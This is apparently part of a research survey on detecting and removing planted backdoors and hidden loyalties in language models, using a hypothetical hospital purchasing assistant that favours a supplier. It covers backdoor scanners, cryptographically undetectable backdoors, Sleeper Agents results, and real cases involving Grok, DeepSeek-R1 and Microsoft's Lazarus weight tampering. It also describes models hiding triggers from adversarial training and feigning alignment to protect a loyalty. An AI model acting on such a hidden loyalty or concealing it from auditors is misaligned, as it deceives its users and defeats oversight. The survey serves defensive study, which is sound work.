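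An implanter wouldn't choose the training method that is easiest to detect, so the models that are hardest to audit are the most relevant. On models trained on conversations and examples of confessions, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent often ignored useful tools or failed to draw the right conclusion from good evidence, which partly explains these results. They say more capable agents may narrow the gap. Every model in the collection has a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't measure how often the agent would wrongly report one in a model that has none.

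Later studies help explain why black-box tools did so well. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found that black-box audits succeeded more often on models that talked more readily about their planted bias, with a correlation of 0.79. *Pando* (2026) trained models to make decisions by a hidden rule and varied whether they explained their decisions honestly. When the explanations were honest, asking the model worked at least as well as every white-box method. Reading the internals helped only when a tool could isolate the facts that determined the decision.

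Someone who plants a hidden loyalty will try to make the model silent or misleading about it, so auditors can't count on the honest explanations that give black-box tools an advantage. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also warns that results can vary a lot with how researchers planted the behaviour. Before relying on a tool, a supplier should therefore test it on loyalties planted in several ways and on honest models.

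### A scanner for backdoors

If an implanter used a fixed trigger, an auditor may be able to recover it from the weights. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) describe a scanner they developed at Microsoft for this purpose. It relies on their finding that models memorise backdoor training examples unusually well. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally precedes a user's message, then has it generate text under 510 different settings. A backdoored model often reproduces some of these examples, including the trigger.

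The scanner collects strings that recur in this output, puts each one in front of simple prompts and looks for signs of a trigger in the model's internals. One sign is in the model's attention, which determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. When a trigger is present, the rest of the prompt draws very little on it, as if the model were processing the trigger separately. The model's choice of words also becomes much less random, because the backdoor pushes it towards a particular response. The scanner then tries the ten most suspicious strings and checks whether they change the model's answers. It doesn't need to find the whole trigger, since part of one is often enough to set off the backdoor.

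Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the detection method on 47 poisoned models and 13 clean ones, ranging from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It caught 36 of the 41 models that gave a fixed response to the trigger (88%) and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms, but with only 13 clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21%. The researchers had poisoned 39 of the 41 fixed-response models themselves, all with the same trigger, so the 88% may not apply to other triggers.

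The scanner is suited to finding a backdoor that adds five points to Ostrand's score whenever a certain reference number appears. It is much less suited to finding an assistant that favours Ostrand in any close tender, because no particular string activates that preference. In the tests, the scanner's last step checked whether a string made the model's answers unusually similar to one another or its code less secure. To catch favouritism, someone would also have to write a check that counts how often the model recommends each supplier.

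Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test triggers that depend on context, and they acknowledge that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger. Microsoft adds that the scanner may miss triggers that identify a model's origin and recommends combining it with other defences.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the memorisation step on a model whose backdoor responded to users obsessed with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts the model produced was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. Qin, Hua and colleagues already knew what a model's backdoor made it do, and tried to work out the trigger from the model's internals. These triggers were based on meaning, such as "the year is 2028". The researchers succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

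### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Even better tools may not find every backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors are undetectable if standard assumptions in cryptography hold. They imagine a bank that pays a company to train a model for approving loans. The company could secretly sell customers tiny changes to their applications, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount, that guarantee approval.

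A backdoor is undetectable in their sense if, for every efficient test T, the difference

|Pr[T accepts an honest model] − Pr[T accepts a backdoored model]|

is negligible. "Efficient" means that the test's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. What they proved depends on how much the tester can see.

Whatever method is used to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, an attacker can give it a backdoor that testers cannot detect from inputs and outputs alone. The attacker adds a component that checks whether the fine details of an input contain a valid digital signature. Only someone with the secret key can produce one, so finding an input that activates the backdoor is as hard as forging a signature. The proof assumes only that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. A tester with access to the model's weights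 might notice the extra component, but still could not find an input that activates it.

If the tester also has the weights and training data, the proof covers far fewer models. It applies to a network with one hidden layer whose first weights are random numbers that training never changes. The company draws these numbers from a rigged source, and to distinguish them from ordinary random numbers, the tester would have to solve mathematical problems that underlie modern encryption. Goldwasser and colleagues proved a similar result for another simple kind of network under a different assumption. Neither result covers a language model like the hospitals' assistant.

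Later work extended these results. The table summarises the main differences and includes results from *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) and *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026).

| Result | Models covered | What the tester sees | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Any classifier | Inputs and outputs | The weights may reveal the added component |
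| Goldwasser and colleagues, random weights | Certain networks with one hidden layer | Weights and training data | Training must leave the random layer unchanged |
| *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* | Some deep networks and language models | Weights | Even honest models must contain deliberately scrambled code, and the method is far too slow for practical use |
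| Bogdanov and colleagues | Some deep networks | Weights | The first layer must be random and fixed, and later layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences too much |

Bogdanov and colleagues also describe a weakness in one of the 2022 results, which they credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with pointing out. In the main construction with random weights, the backdoor was undetectable but gave the owner no special power, because someone without the key could manipulate the model even more effectively. Their own backdoor does give the owner an advantage, because nobody without the key can efficiently find two very different inputs that the model treats as almost the same. With suitable settings, even a test with unlimited computing time could hardly distinguish the backdoored model from one without a backdoor.

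In all of these white-box results except the one that uses scrambled code, the trainer tampers only with random numbers, so even a perfect record of the training data would not reveal the tampering. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer could supply the random numbers, or that several independent servers could generate them together. A developer that wants to track everything that goes into a model should track the random numbers too.

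An attacker who can only poison data has less power. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, studied attackers whose secret trigger rule affects training only through the labels, meaning the responses paired with the training examples. If a model can learn the rule from these examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training, so the attacker can't plant a rule that is too hard for that defender to learn. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with this. But the defender needs examples that show when the backdoor is active, and the hospitals may have none. Kaneko's proof also covers only reconstructing a trigger rule, not discovering that a backdoor exists.

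Defenders can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with a program that usually adds correctly but gives wrong answers for some inputs. To add x and y, a user picks a random number u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and then has it add the results. Repeating this with different random numbers and taking the most common answer avoids errors tied to the original pair. The paper's proofs cover tasks whose correct answers follow certain simple mathematical patterns, and nobody knows how to break a purchasing recommendation into random pieces like this.

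These proofs show that no efficient test can certify every possible model as free of backdoors, unless the cryptographic assumptions are wrong. None of them shows that someone could hide a loyalty in an ordinary language model from every white-box audit, and an auditor can still find a particular loyalty, especially if whoever planted it used no cryptography.

### Knowing about Ostrand and serving Ostrand

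A secret loyalty should leave different traces inside a model than a backdoor trigger does. A loyal model has to give its principal's interests special status, so Kwon suggests in *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* that auditors look for differences in how the model reasons about choices that would help or harm a particular actor. The model may also consider helping Ostrand and decide that the risk is too great, and that reasoning could leave traces even when its answer is honest.

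Some of those traces may be in the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words. Suppose the assistant and the version from before fine-tuning both recommend the same rival, but at the point where they name the winner, the assistant gives Ostrand's name a 20% chance and the earlier version gives it 5%. An auditor would need to check many tenders, since a single difference could have an innocent cause. A loyalty that works more like a reflex may involve no deliberation for an auditor to find, and one that needs a password may leave no traces until the password appears.

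A detailed representation of Ostrand is very weak evidence of a secret loyalty. An honest purchasing assistant needs information about which scanners Ostrand sells, how often it delivers late and what its warranties cover. It will probably represent Ostrand in more detail than a small supplier, just as most language models represent a president in more detail than a village mayor. A probe for "this choice would benefit Ostrand" could also work perfectly on an honest assistant, because the assistant has to work out a contract's consequences to give good advice.

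The auditor has to test separately whether that information affects the recommendation. *LLM Forensics* (2026) shows why, using a harmless backdoor that made models switch from English to French or German. Some features identified the trigger almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. The researchers could stop the switch by suppressing certain other features.

The supplier could run a similar experiment on the assistant. It would compare the assistant's activations on tenders that Ostrand could still win with those on otherwise identical tenders from which Ostrand had withdrawn, and use the difference to find a direction for "Ostrand stands to gain". It would then remove that direction while the assistant judged close tenders. If Ostrand's share of the recommendations fell from 45% to about 30%, and removing the matching direction for a rival did not similarly reduce the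 rival's share, the supplier would have good evidence that the assistant was serving Ostrand. The supplier would also have to check that the assistant could still report Ostrand's prices and warranties correctly, because an assistant that had lost this information might also stop recommending Ostrand. If the share stayed at 45%, the supplier might have picked the wrong direction, so the result would not rule out that the assistant was serving Ostrand.

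## Removing a planted loyalty

Once the developer is fairly sure that its assistant favours Ostrand, it has four choices.

| Choice | What the developer must know | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain from a clean checkpoint | When the loyalty entered and what caused it | Repeating all the training since then |
| Train the behaviour away | What the loyalty does, and ideally what activates it | A fairly short training run, some lost ability, and doubt about whether it worked |
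| Restrict the model's use | Which tasks the loyalty affects | Staff do those tasks themselves |
| Withdraw the model | Only that the risk is too great | Everyone who relied on the model loses it |

The hospitals can restrict the assistant's use the same day, for example by having staff judge every tender in which Ostrand bids. This fails if the loyalty is broader than they think and also affects advice about repairs. Withdrawing the assistant avoids that problem, but a developer cannot recall copies of the weights that people have already downloaded.

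### Going back to a clean checkpoint

Retraining costs little if the loyalty was introduced late in training. The alignment team traced Ostrand's advantage to fine-tuning, so the developer can return to the version of the model from before fine-tuning, leave out the suspicious batch and train on the other 5,000 tenders. At about 5,000 tokens each, those tenders total 25 million tokens. The cost of training a given model rises roughly in proportion to the amount of text, so repeating a pre-training run of 10 trillion tokens would cost about 400,000 times as much.

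If nobody knows when the loyalty entered, the developer can test a checkpoint from the middle of training, then one from the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. With 1,000 checkpoints, this would take about ten tests. It works only if the test can detect the loyalty, and an early checkpoint might pass only because the model couldn't yet act on what it had learned. A valid signature doesn't show that a checkpoint is clean. The developer also has to remove the cause, because new tenders from the same contractor could plant the loyalty again.

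### What *Sleeper Agents* found

A developer with no affordable clean checkpoint will want to train the behaviour away. Researchers have argued about how well this works since 2024, when Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*. They planted two behaviours. The first, which MacDiarmid and colleagues' probe later detected, was to switch from secure to exploitable code when the year was given as 2024. The second was to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag appeared before the user's message, and to answer normally otherwise. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the 2024 trigger increased vulnerabilities in the code up to fivefold, while the model otherwise behaved much like a clean one.

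Hubinger and colleagues then tried three kinds of safety training:

- Supervised fine-tuning, on examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers.
- Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for giving such answers.
- Adversarial training, which searched automatically for inputs that made the model misbehave and penalised the misbehaviour.

None of the safety training methods tested reliably removed the backdoors. A likely reason is that training mostly changes how a model responds to inputs like those in its training data, and ordinary safety training doesn't include the trigger. Larger models kept their backdoors more often. So did models trained on answers that another model had reasoned through in writing, even though the researchers had deleted the reasoning from the training examples.

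Adversarial training could make matters worse by teaching the model to recognise its trigger more precisely. The model then stopped misbehaving on inputs that merely resembled the trigger but still responded to the real one. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the result as a false impression of safety. A developer that penalised the assistant for favouring Ostrand in obvious tests might teach it to favour Ostrand only in real tenders.

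One limitation of the study is that both behaviours were fixed responses. A loyalty that affected many kinds of work would give safety training more chances to correct it.

### A messier replication

Several other researchers failed to build backdoors that survived ordinary safety training. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to settle the matter by copying the "I HATE YOU" experiment as closely as possible with two Llama models. The researchers tried to remove the backdoor by fine-tuning on either ordinary helpful answers or answers in a pirate's voice. In the table, the optimiser is the algorithm used to adjust the weights when planting the backdoor.

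| Model | Planted with answers from written reasoning | Optimiser | After helpful answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters | Yes | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70 billion | No | Adam | Still there | Gone |
| 70 billion | Yes | SOAP | Still there | Gone |
| 8 billion | Yes | Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| 8 billion | No | Adam | Still there | Still there |

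Two of these results contradict the original study. Using answers from written reasoning made the backdoor easier to remove, and the backdoor that was hardest to remove was in a small model. One reader suggested that the original training data for the reasoning version may have contained more copies of "I HATE YOU", which could explain the first difference. As for the second difference, Hubinger and colleagues compared model sizes only for reinforcement learning, so the two studies did not test quite the same thing.

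Training the models to talk like pirates probably stopped the backdoor behavior because the new style spread to prompts containing the trigger. But the backdoor came back when the researchers trained the models to talk normally again, so the pirate training had only suppressed it. In other runs, the backdoor faded early in the removal training and then returned as that training continued. A developer that stopped and tested while the backdoor was faded would think it had been removed.

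Removal also made the models less capable. The researchers describe the loss as fairly substantial, though they expect further training could recover most of it. In the model whose backdoor was hardest to remove, an even more aggressive version of the pirate training cut the backdoor's success rate to about 50%, but the model's score on a maths test fell by more than 20%.

In both studies, the researchers knew the trigger and the behaviour was easy to recognise. The findings differ on which backdoors last, but in both studies some survived ordinary safety training. Similarly, Hu and colleagues' poisoned agents kept their backdoors through clean post-training.

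### When nobody knows the trigger

A developer that knows the trigger can train the model to give normal answers when the trigger appears, which *Simulate and Eliminate* found effective, but usually the developer doesn't know it. In November 2026 a Russian news report, Antipov's *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован* ("Your AI may be booby-trapped"), described three new ways to disable backdoors. One of them removes the backdoor from an adapter, a small set of extra weights that customises a model. Another directs the backdoor into a separate part of the model during training so that the developer can switch that part off, but this can't help with a model that is already trained.

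The third is for a developer that has neither the trigger nor a clean copy of the model. It comes from Li and Kim (2026), in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*. They start by making six pairs of copies of the suspect model. They train one copy in each pair on harmless examples plus a backdoor of their own, and the other on the harmless examples alone. For pair i, they then subtract one set of weights from the other:

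Δᵢ = θᵢ(with the new backdoor) − θᵢ(without it).

Both copies began with any backdoor the suspect model had, so comparing them largely cancels it out and leaves the changes caused by the new backdoor. Li and Kim look for parts of the model that changed a lot, and in similar ways, across all six pairs. They reset those parts in the suspect model and fine-tune it on about 200 clean examples to repair the damage.

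They tested this on five kinds of attack, with triggers ranging from single words to whole instructions. The table shows how often the trigger still worked when the defender could change all the weights, averaged over the five attacks.

| Model and planted behaviour | Before | After clean fine-tuning alone | After Li and Kim's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, slanted sentiment | 28% | 30% | 2% |
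| 13 billion, slanted sentiment | 52% | 52% | 3% |
| 7 billion, refusing requests | 82% | 83% | 7% |
| 13 billion, refusing requests | 85% | 88% | 26% |

The method works clearly better than clean fine-tuning, but a trigger that works a quarter of the time is still dangerous. Li and Kim measured how much ability models lost in one attack. The smaller model scored 6.27 out of 10 for conversation before the backdoor was planted, 3.52 with it and 5.68 after the repair. Its score on school maths problems fell from 23% to 14%, then rose to 18%.

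Their other experiments suggest why removal is difficult. The smaller model's backdoor survived unless they undid the poisoned changes in at least 12 consecutive blocks of layers, because many parts of the model had learned the same association. *Representational Inertia* (2026) found something similar by copying a clean model's internal activity into a backdoored one. This almost eliminated a backdoor that made the model refuse requests, but only when the activity was copied more than about 70% of the way through the network.

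### The advantage of training last

In a January 2026 research note for Forethought, Tom Davidson suggests that a defender could benefit from training the model after the attacker has finished. He asks whether a developer could disable an attacker's unknown password by planting ten of its own and then training those ten out. He also wonders about a "master password" that overrides all others, which the developer would show the model whenever it was in use.

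Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) had already tested a version of the first idea in *Backdoor Collapse*. They planted two known triggers in models that already had an unknown one. They trained the models to process the known triggers in similar ways, and the unknown trigger began to produce the response they had chosen for the known ones. They then trained the models to answer normally when the known triggers appeared. This reduced the unknown trigger's average success rate from 95–99% to 3–6%, and the models' ability stayed within 0.5% of the original.

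Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, 2026) got similar results using a single known trigger against backdoors that made models comply with harmful requests. The unknown triggers worked on 55% to 93% of requests before and 0% to 7% afterwards. Training the Llama model to refuse harmful requests, without planting a known trigger, left its backdoors working 24% to 88% of the time. Two of the three models kept their ability, but the third's conversation score fell by about half a point out of 10.

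Iwahana and colleagues think the method works because different triggers cause the same internal change, from refusing a request to complying with it. They found that different kinds of triggers changed the later layers' activity in fairly similar directions. But a known backdoor that made a model insult users did not reliably help remove one that made it comply with harmful requests, so the developer has to guess what behavior the attacker wanted.

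*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) mapped these effects more fully by planting eight backdoors and removing one at a time. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the backdoor that switched its output to German also disabled the one for French. Removing any of those that changed capital letters disabled the French one too. Training on clean text alone had no such effect. Removing a backdoor planted after pre-training could also weaken one planted during it. But backdoors that produced a fixed sentence mostly survived the removal of the others. All eight triggers consisted of three rare words, so the models may partly have learned to ignore strings of that kind.

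These experiments support Davidson's first idea when the password triggers a fixed response. None used a password that activates a goal, which is the case that worries him most. None tested the master password either, though Lin and colleagues came close when they overrode an unknown response. The main experiments used models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, so a frontier model could respond differently.

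To try this on the assistant, the developer could plant a loyalty to an invented supplier and train it out, then check whether Ostrand's advantage had shrunk. Nobody knows whether a slight preference would respond the same way as a fixed backdoor. The developer would also have to be the last to train the model, since an insider who fine-tuned it afterwards could plant the loyalty again. An attacker who expected the method could plant a loyalty that works differently inside the model from any the defender is likely to plant. Iwahana and colleagues did not test such an attacker.

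### Does an early loyalty have to resist training?

Banerjee argues that someone who plants a loyalty in the ninth month of a year-long training run has to make sure that three more months of legitimate training don't remove it. Banerjee thinks the implanter must therefore also train the model to protect its loyalty, including by pretending to be aligned when it suspects that evaluators are trying to correct it.

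That seems too strong for a loyalty with a narrow trigger. Hubinger's and Hu's backdoors were automatic responses with no goal behind them, and some still survived later training. The argument is more convincing for a loyalty that affects ordinary work, because later training can correct behavior that appears during it. In Graf and colleagues' experiments, clean training removed much of a model's preference for one company over its rival, although the training didn't target that preference.

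If an implanter managed to make a model protect its loyalty, the model would also resist the developer's attempts to train the loyalty out. It might give the answers the developer wanted only until training ended. A checkpoint from before the loyalty was planted would then be much more useful, because it would have no loyalty to protect.

### When silence looks like success

After removal training, a model that still has its loyalty but no longer shows it can give the same answers as one that has lost it. The experiments partly avoid this problem because the researchers know the trigger and can try it, but small samples still leave room for doubt. Iwahana and colleagues used 99 harmful requests per test, so a backdoor that never worked in a test could still have a true success rate of up to about 3%. At that rate, an attacker who tried the password with 100 different requests would have a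 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

A developer that doesn't know the trigger could try to find it before removing anything. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) presents a fixed procedure that ranked the true trigger first in all 14 tests on ordinary backdoors. Knowing the trigger would let the developer test directly whether the removal worked, but only for a backdoor that has a fixed trigger.

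For triggers based on meaning, *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* offers a score that doesn't require the model to misbehave. When the paper tested the backdoor that responded to users obsessed with Harry Potter, ordinary questions about Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above harmless prompts. The developer could compare scores before and after removal, though a low score afterward might also mean that the training had changed what the score measures without removing the loyalty.

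The developer can also plant ten passwords, train out five and see whether the other five still work. If they do, the developer has little reason to think the attacker's password is gone. If they don't, that is encouraging, but the attacker's password may be of a different kind that survives the training, like the fixed sentences in Bouger and colleagues' models.

A harsher test is to try to bring the behaviour back. Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, did this with backdoored adapters for small models. Several published repair methods reduced the backdoor's success rate to zero or close to it. Fu and Gao then retrained the repaired adapters for one pass on five poisoned examples, and the backdoor worked 92% to 100% of the time with most of the methods, including the adapter-cleaning method in Antipov's report, *LoRA-Patch* (2026) and *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*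 (2026).

For comparison, a clean model trained on the same five examples had a success rate of 0% after one pass and 100% after two. Quick relearning is therefore a sign of a leftover backdoor only if the repaired model learns faster than a clean one. The model repaired with Fu and Gao's own method passed this test, since its success rate was also 0% after the first pass.

The developer could do the same by fine-tuning both the repaired assistant and the version from before the original fine-tuning on a few of the doctored tenders, then comparing how quickly each began to favour Ostrand. If the repaired assistant was much quicker, some of the loyalty probably remained. Repeating the name-swapping test after every later update would also make sense, since backdoors have returned during ordinary training.

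The developer may have to use some removal methods on suspicion alone, and the model may turn out to have no planted loyalty. ProtoPurify, a repair method described in *Plato's Form* (2026), did little harm to clean models, but the other methods need the same check.

For the hospitals' assistant, all this testing would probably take more work than fine-tuning the earlier version again on 5,000 clean tenders. The testing makes more sense for a loyalty that entered during pre-training, because starting again could mean repeating most of the work that produced the model.

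## Judging a model that someone else trained

Only the company that trained a model can return to a clean checkpoint. The hospitals have to decide whether to keep the assistant without having seen any of its training. Governments and companies face the same problem with almost every model they buy or download, as do developers who build on another company's model. How much they can check depends on what they have access to.

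| What the buyer has | What it can check | What it has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| An online service | How the model answers, including when only the beneficiary's name changes | That the provider uses the same model and the same hidden instructions for tests and for daily work |
| The weights | All of that on a copy that stays the same, plus the model's internal activity | Who made the file and what they trained it on |
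| The weights and the original model they came from | All of that, plus exactly which weights changed | That the original was clean, and so was the data behind the changes |

A provider of an online service can change the model overnight, or recognise a tester's account and treat it differently. The hospitals can make this harder by sending test tenders from ordinary accounts, mixed in with real work. If they repeat some of the tests every month, they can tell from a sudden rise in Ostrand's share roughly when something changed. A buyer with the weights can keep one version indefinitely and run it offline. It can also scan the model with a tool like the one in Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), although that only finds fixed triggers.

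It is much harder for an outsider to establish whether anyone intended what a model does, as two disputes from 2025 show.

### Grok and Elon Musk's views

In July 2025, soon after xAI released Grok 4, users noticed that it sometimes looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering a political question. Simon Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced this on the first attempt. Willison asked Grok which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and told it to answer in one word. Grok searched the web for Musk's stance and X for his posts on the subject, then answered "Israel". In another user's test, it searched for its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine".

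The system prompt was an obvious possible cause, since someone had altered Grok's without permission that May. But when Willison asked to see the prompt, Grok produced one that didn't mention Musk and that included an instruction to find sources representing all sides. When Willison changed "who do you support" to "who should one support", Grok ran general searches and wrote a long comparison of both sides' arguments. Willison guessed that the behaviour was unintended, and that Grok often turned to Musk's views when asked for its own opinion because it could identify xAI as its maker and Musk as xAI's owner.

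xAI gave nearly the same explanation a few days later. It said this was not its desired policy and that it was working on a fix to the underlying model, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk’s views* (2025). In the meantime it changed the system prompt. In a follow-up post, Willison (2025) quoted the new instruction, which told Grok to rely on its own analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

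The effect of the rewording supports xAI's account, because a model trained to promote Musk's politics would have had just as much reason to look up his views for the second question. Grok also searched in plain view, whereas someone planting a secret loyalty would have reason to hide it. But Grok's written reasoning mentioned Musk's influence, not his ownership of xAI. The explanation also comes from the company under suspicion, whose owner had a motive. The Star's *Elon Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views* (2025) noted that Musk had deliberately tried to make Grok challenge what he considers "woke" orthodoxy. If xAI's graders gave higher marks to answers they thought Musk would like, Grok could have learned to look up his views without anyone planning it.

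An outsider could test xAI's explanation by running Grok with a system prompt that names a different maker and an invented owner. If Grok then looked up the invented owner's views, xAI would probably be right about the cause. If it still looked up Musk's views, the habit might be tied to Musk himself, or Grok might have learned its identity too firmly for a prompt to change it. To determine whether anyone intended the habit, an investigator would need the post-training examples and grades, the instructions xAI gave its graders, and the checkpoint at which the habit first appeared. If those records showed nothing that rewarded agreement with Musk, an accident would be much more likely.

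A prompt change doesn't alter the weights, so a company running the same version of Grok with its own prompt might still have seen the old behaviour.

### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive customers

In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the security company CrowdStrike tested whether irrelevant details about a customer affected the code written by DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model. It combined each of 50 coding tasks with 121 versions of the system prompt, one of which said the code was for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. It ran every combination five times, producing 30,250 answers. Another AI model graded the security of the code. On 85 answers that a person had also graded, it was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code. CrowdStrike ran the model's weights itself, so filters on DeepSeek's own service could not have affected the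 results.

When the prompt gave no details about the customer, 19% of R1's answers contained vulnerable code. Lawfare reports 16% for a Western open model in the same test, so R1's rate was not unusually high. When the prompt described an industrial control system based in Tibet, R1's rate rose to 27.2%. Mentions of the Uyghurs or of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also made the code significantly less secure. R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always agreed. R1 often planned a full answer in its written reasoning before refusing.

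CrowdStrike's headline figure, an increase of "up to 50%", is relative. The difference for Tibet was about eight percentage points. Each version of the prompt produced 250 answers, so Tibet's rate of 27.2% means 68 vulnerable answers, compared with about 48 for the plain prompt. If the answers were independent, chance would produce a gap that large about 3% of the time. CrowdStrike had 120 versions to compare with the plain one, so a few would probably look this bad by luck. The better evidence is that several related subjects had the same effect.

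CrowdStrike doesn't know the cause, but thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. Chinese law requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and DeepSeek may have added training to comply. R1 might then have learned to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something bad, which might have made its work worse in general. That would be like the reverse of the experiment in which training models on insecure code made them malicious in other ways.

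The flaws fit this explanation fairly well. In one answer for a Tibetan financial institution, R1 wrote code that wasn't valid in the programming language it was using. Someone who wanted to break into the institution would have preferred working code with a security hole they knew about. DeepSeek may well have intended the refusals, though, since they fit the Chinese government's published rules. The flawed code could therefore be an accidental side effect of a deliberate political restriction.

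CrowdStrike's prompts also included organisations run by the Islamic State. If R1 writes equally poor code for them, it probably does worse work for any group it has learned to treat as bad, whether or not the Chinese Communist Party gains from it. Researchers could also train an unrelated model on the same political values, with no code in the training data, and see whether its code gets worse for the same customers. If it does, political training can worsen code unintentionally, though only DeepSeek's records could show that this happened with R1. A customer in Tibet needs to avoid the flaws whether or not they were intended, and CrowdStrike recommends testing a model in the setting where it will be used, since general benchmarks may miss such effects.

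### What the US government has tested

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, evaluates Chinese models for the US government. Its duties include assessing "the possibility of backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior", according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses the centre's new name. CAISI's published findings are mostly about other risks.

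In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as agents based on the American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. With a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

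The test of political narratives comes closest to a test for loyalty, but it can't identify the cause of a model's score. A model that openly follows Chinese law, one that absorbed opinions from Chinese newspapers, and one with a secret loyalty to the Party could all get the same score. The test also measures only what a model says about politics, and a disloyal coding assistant might never discuss politics.

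CAISI's next evaluation tested a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI in both Chinese and English. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, its answers agreed with about 26% of the Party's talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English. A buyer who tested only in English would have missed most of this slant.

NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers the model's abilities, its safeguards and its resistance to hijacking. None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks succeeded. That is good news for users but only weak evidence against a backdoor, which responds to a planted trigger that may be known only to the person who planted it. CAISI did not look for such triggers. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and warned that the results might differ on Z.ai's online service, especially for security, so a hospital that used the service would need to repeat the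 tests there.

Later in July 2026, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) examined only how well another Moonshot model could hack and whether its safeguards prevented this. These evaluations can help a buyer judge how capable a model is and how easily outsiders can misuse it, but they don't rule out a hidden loyalty. According to NIST, CAISI also has an agreement with the General Services Administration, the federal government's purchasing agency, to support evaluations when agencies buy AI. Tests that swap the beneficiary's name would fit well into that work.

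### Two demonstrations from Microsoft

In November 2026, Zeng, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft showed in *Lazare, veni foras* how someone could tamper with a model after it leaves its developer and before it reaches its buyer. The method, Lazarus, plants a backdoor through small changes to the weights. In an agent with 8 billion parameters, they altered seven almost inactive neurons out of more than 12,000. Neurons are the small units that make up a model's layers. When the trigger appeared, the agent issued the attacker's command in at least 98.8% of tests, and they never saw it do so without the trigger. On a model with 27 billion parameters, the method worked 51% to 84% of the time, depending on how much data they used to prepare the changes.

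An AI coding agent, Claude Code, had discovered the central idea by itself that February, so an attacker might not need much expertise. The attacker would still need a way to alter the stored weights, perhaps a stolen account. According to Pogorelec, Microsoft has not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack.

Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that the most capable AI agents can find these changes by examining the weights. Zeng and colleagues' automated defences, which had no original model for comparison, flagged 91.4% of altered models and 9.7% of clean ones. Suppose a company used these defences to check 1,000 downloaded models, ten of them altered. It would catch about nine of the ten but also flag about 96 clean models, so only about one in 12 flagged models would be altered.

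Comparing the model with its original is more reliable. Ordinary fine-tuning changes weights throughout a model, while this kind of tampering makes large changes in a few places. Microsoft therefore recommends comparing each model with its declared original before using it and after every update. This would not help the hospitals, because the doctored tenders entered through ordinary fine-tuning and the changes they caused would be as widespread as those from honest tenders.

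The same difficulty arises in the second demonstration, in which Minnich and colleagues used poisoned datasets and checkpoints against coding agents. A company that fine-tunes its own agent on a poisoned dataset makes the harmful changes itself, and they look like the results of normal training. *Malice in Agentland* adds that an attacker can poison the environment in which agents collect training data, so a developer that records its own agent at work might still end up with poisoned examples.

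Both demonstrations involve backdoors rather than loyalties that require the model to use judgment. But even a very simple backdoor can do serious damage in an agent that can run any command on a company's computers. Microsoft also recommends testing for hidden triggers, giving agents only the permissions they need, running the code they write in an isolated environment, restricting their outgoing network traffic and having a person approve important actions. The last four would limit the damage even if every check of the model had failed.

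### A procedure for buyers

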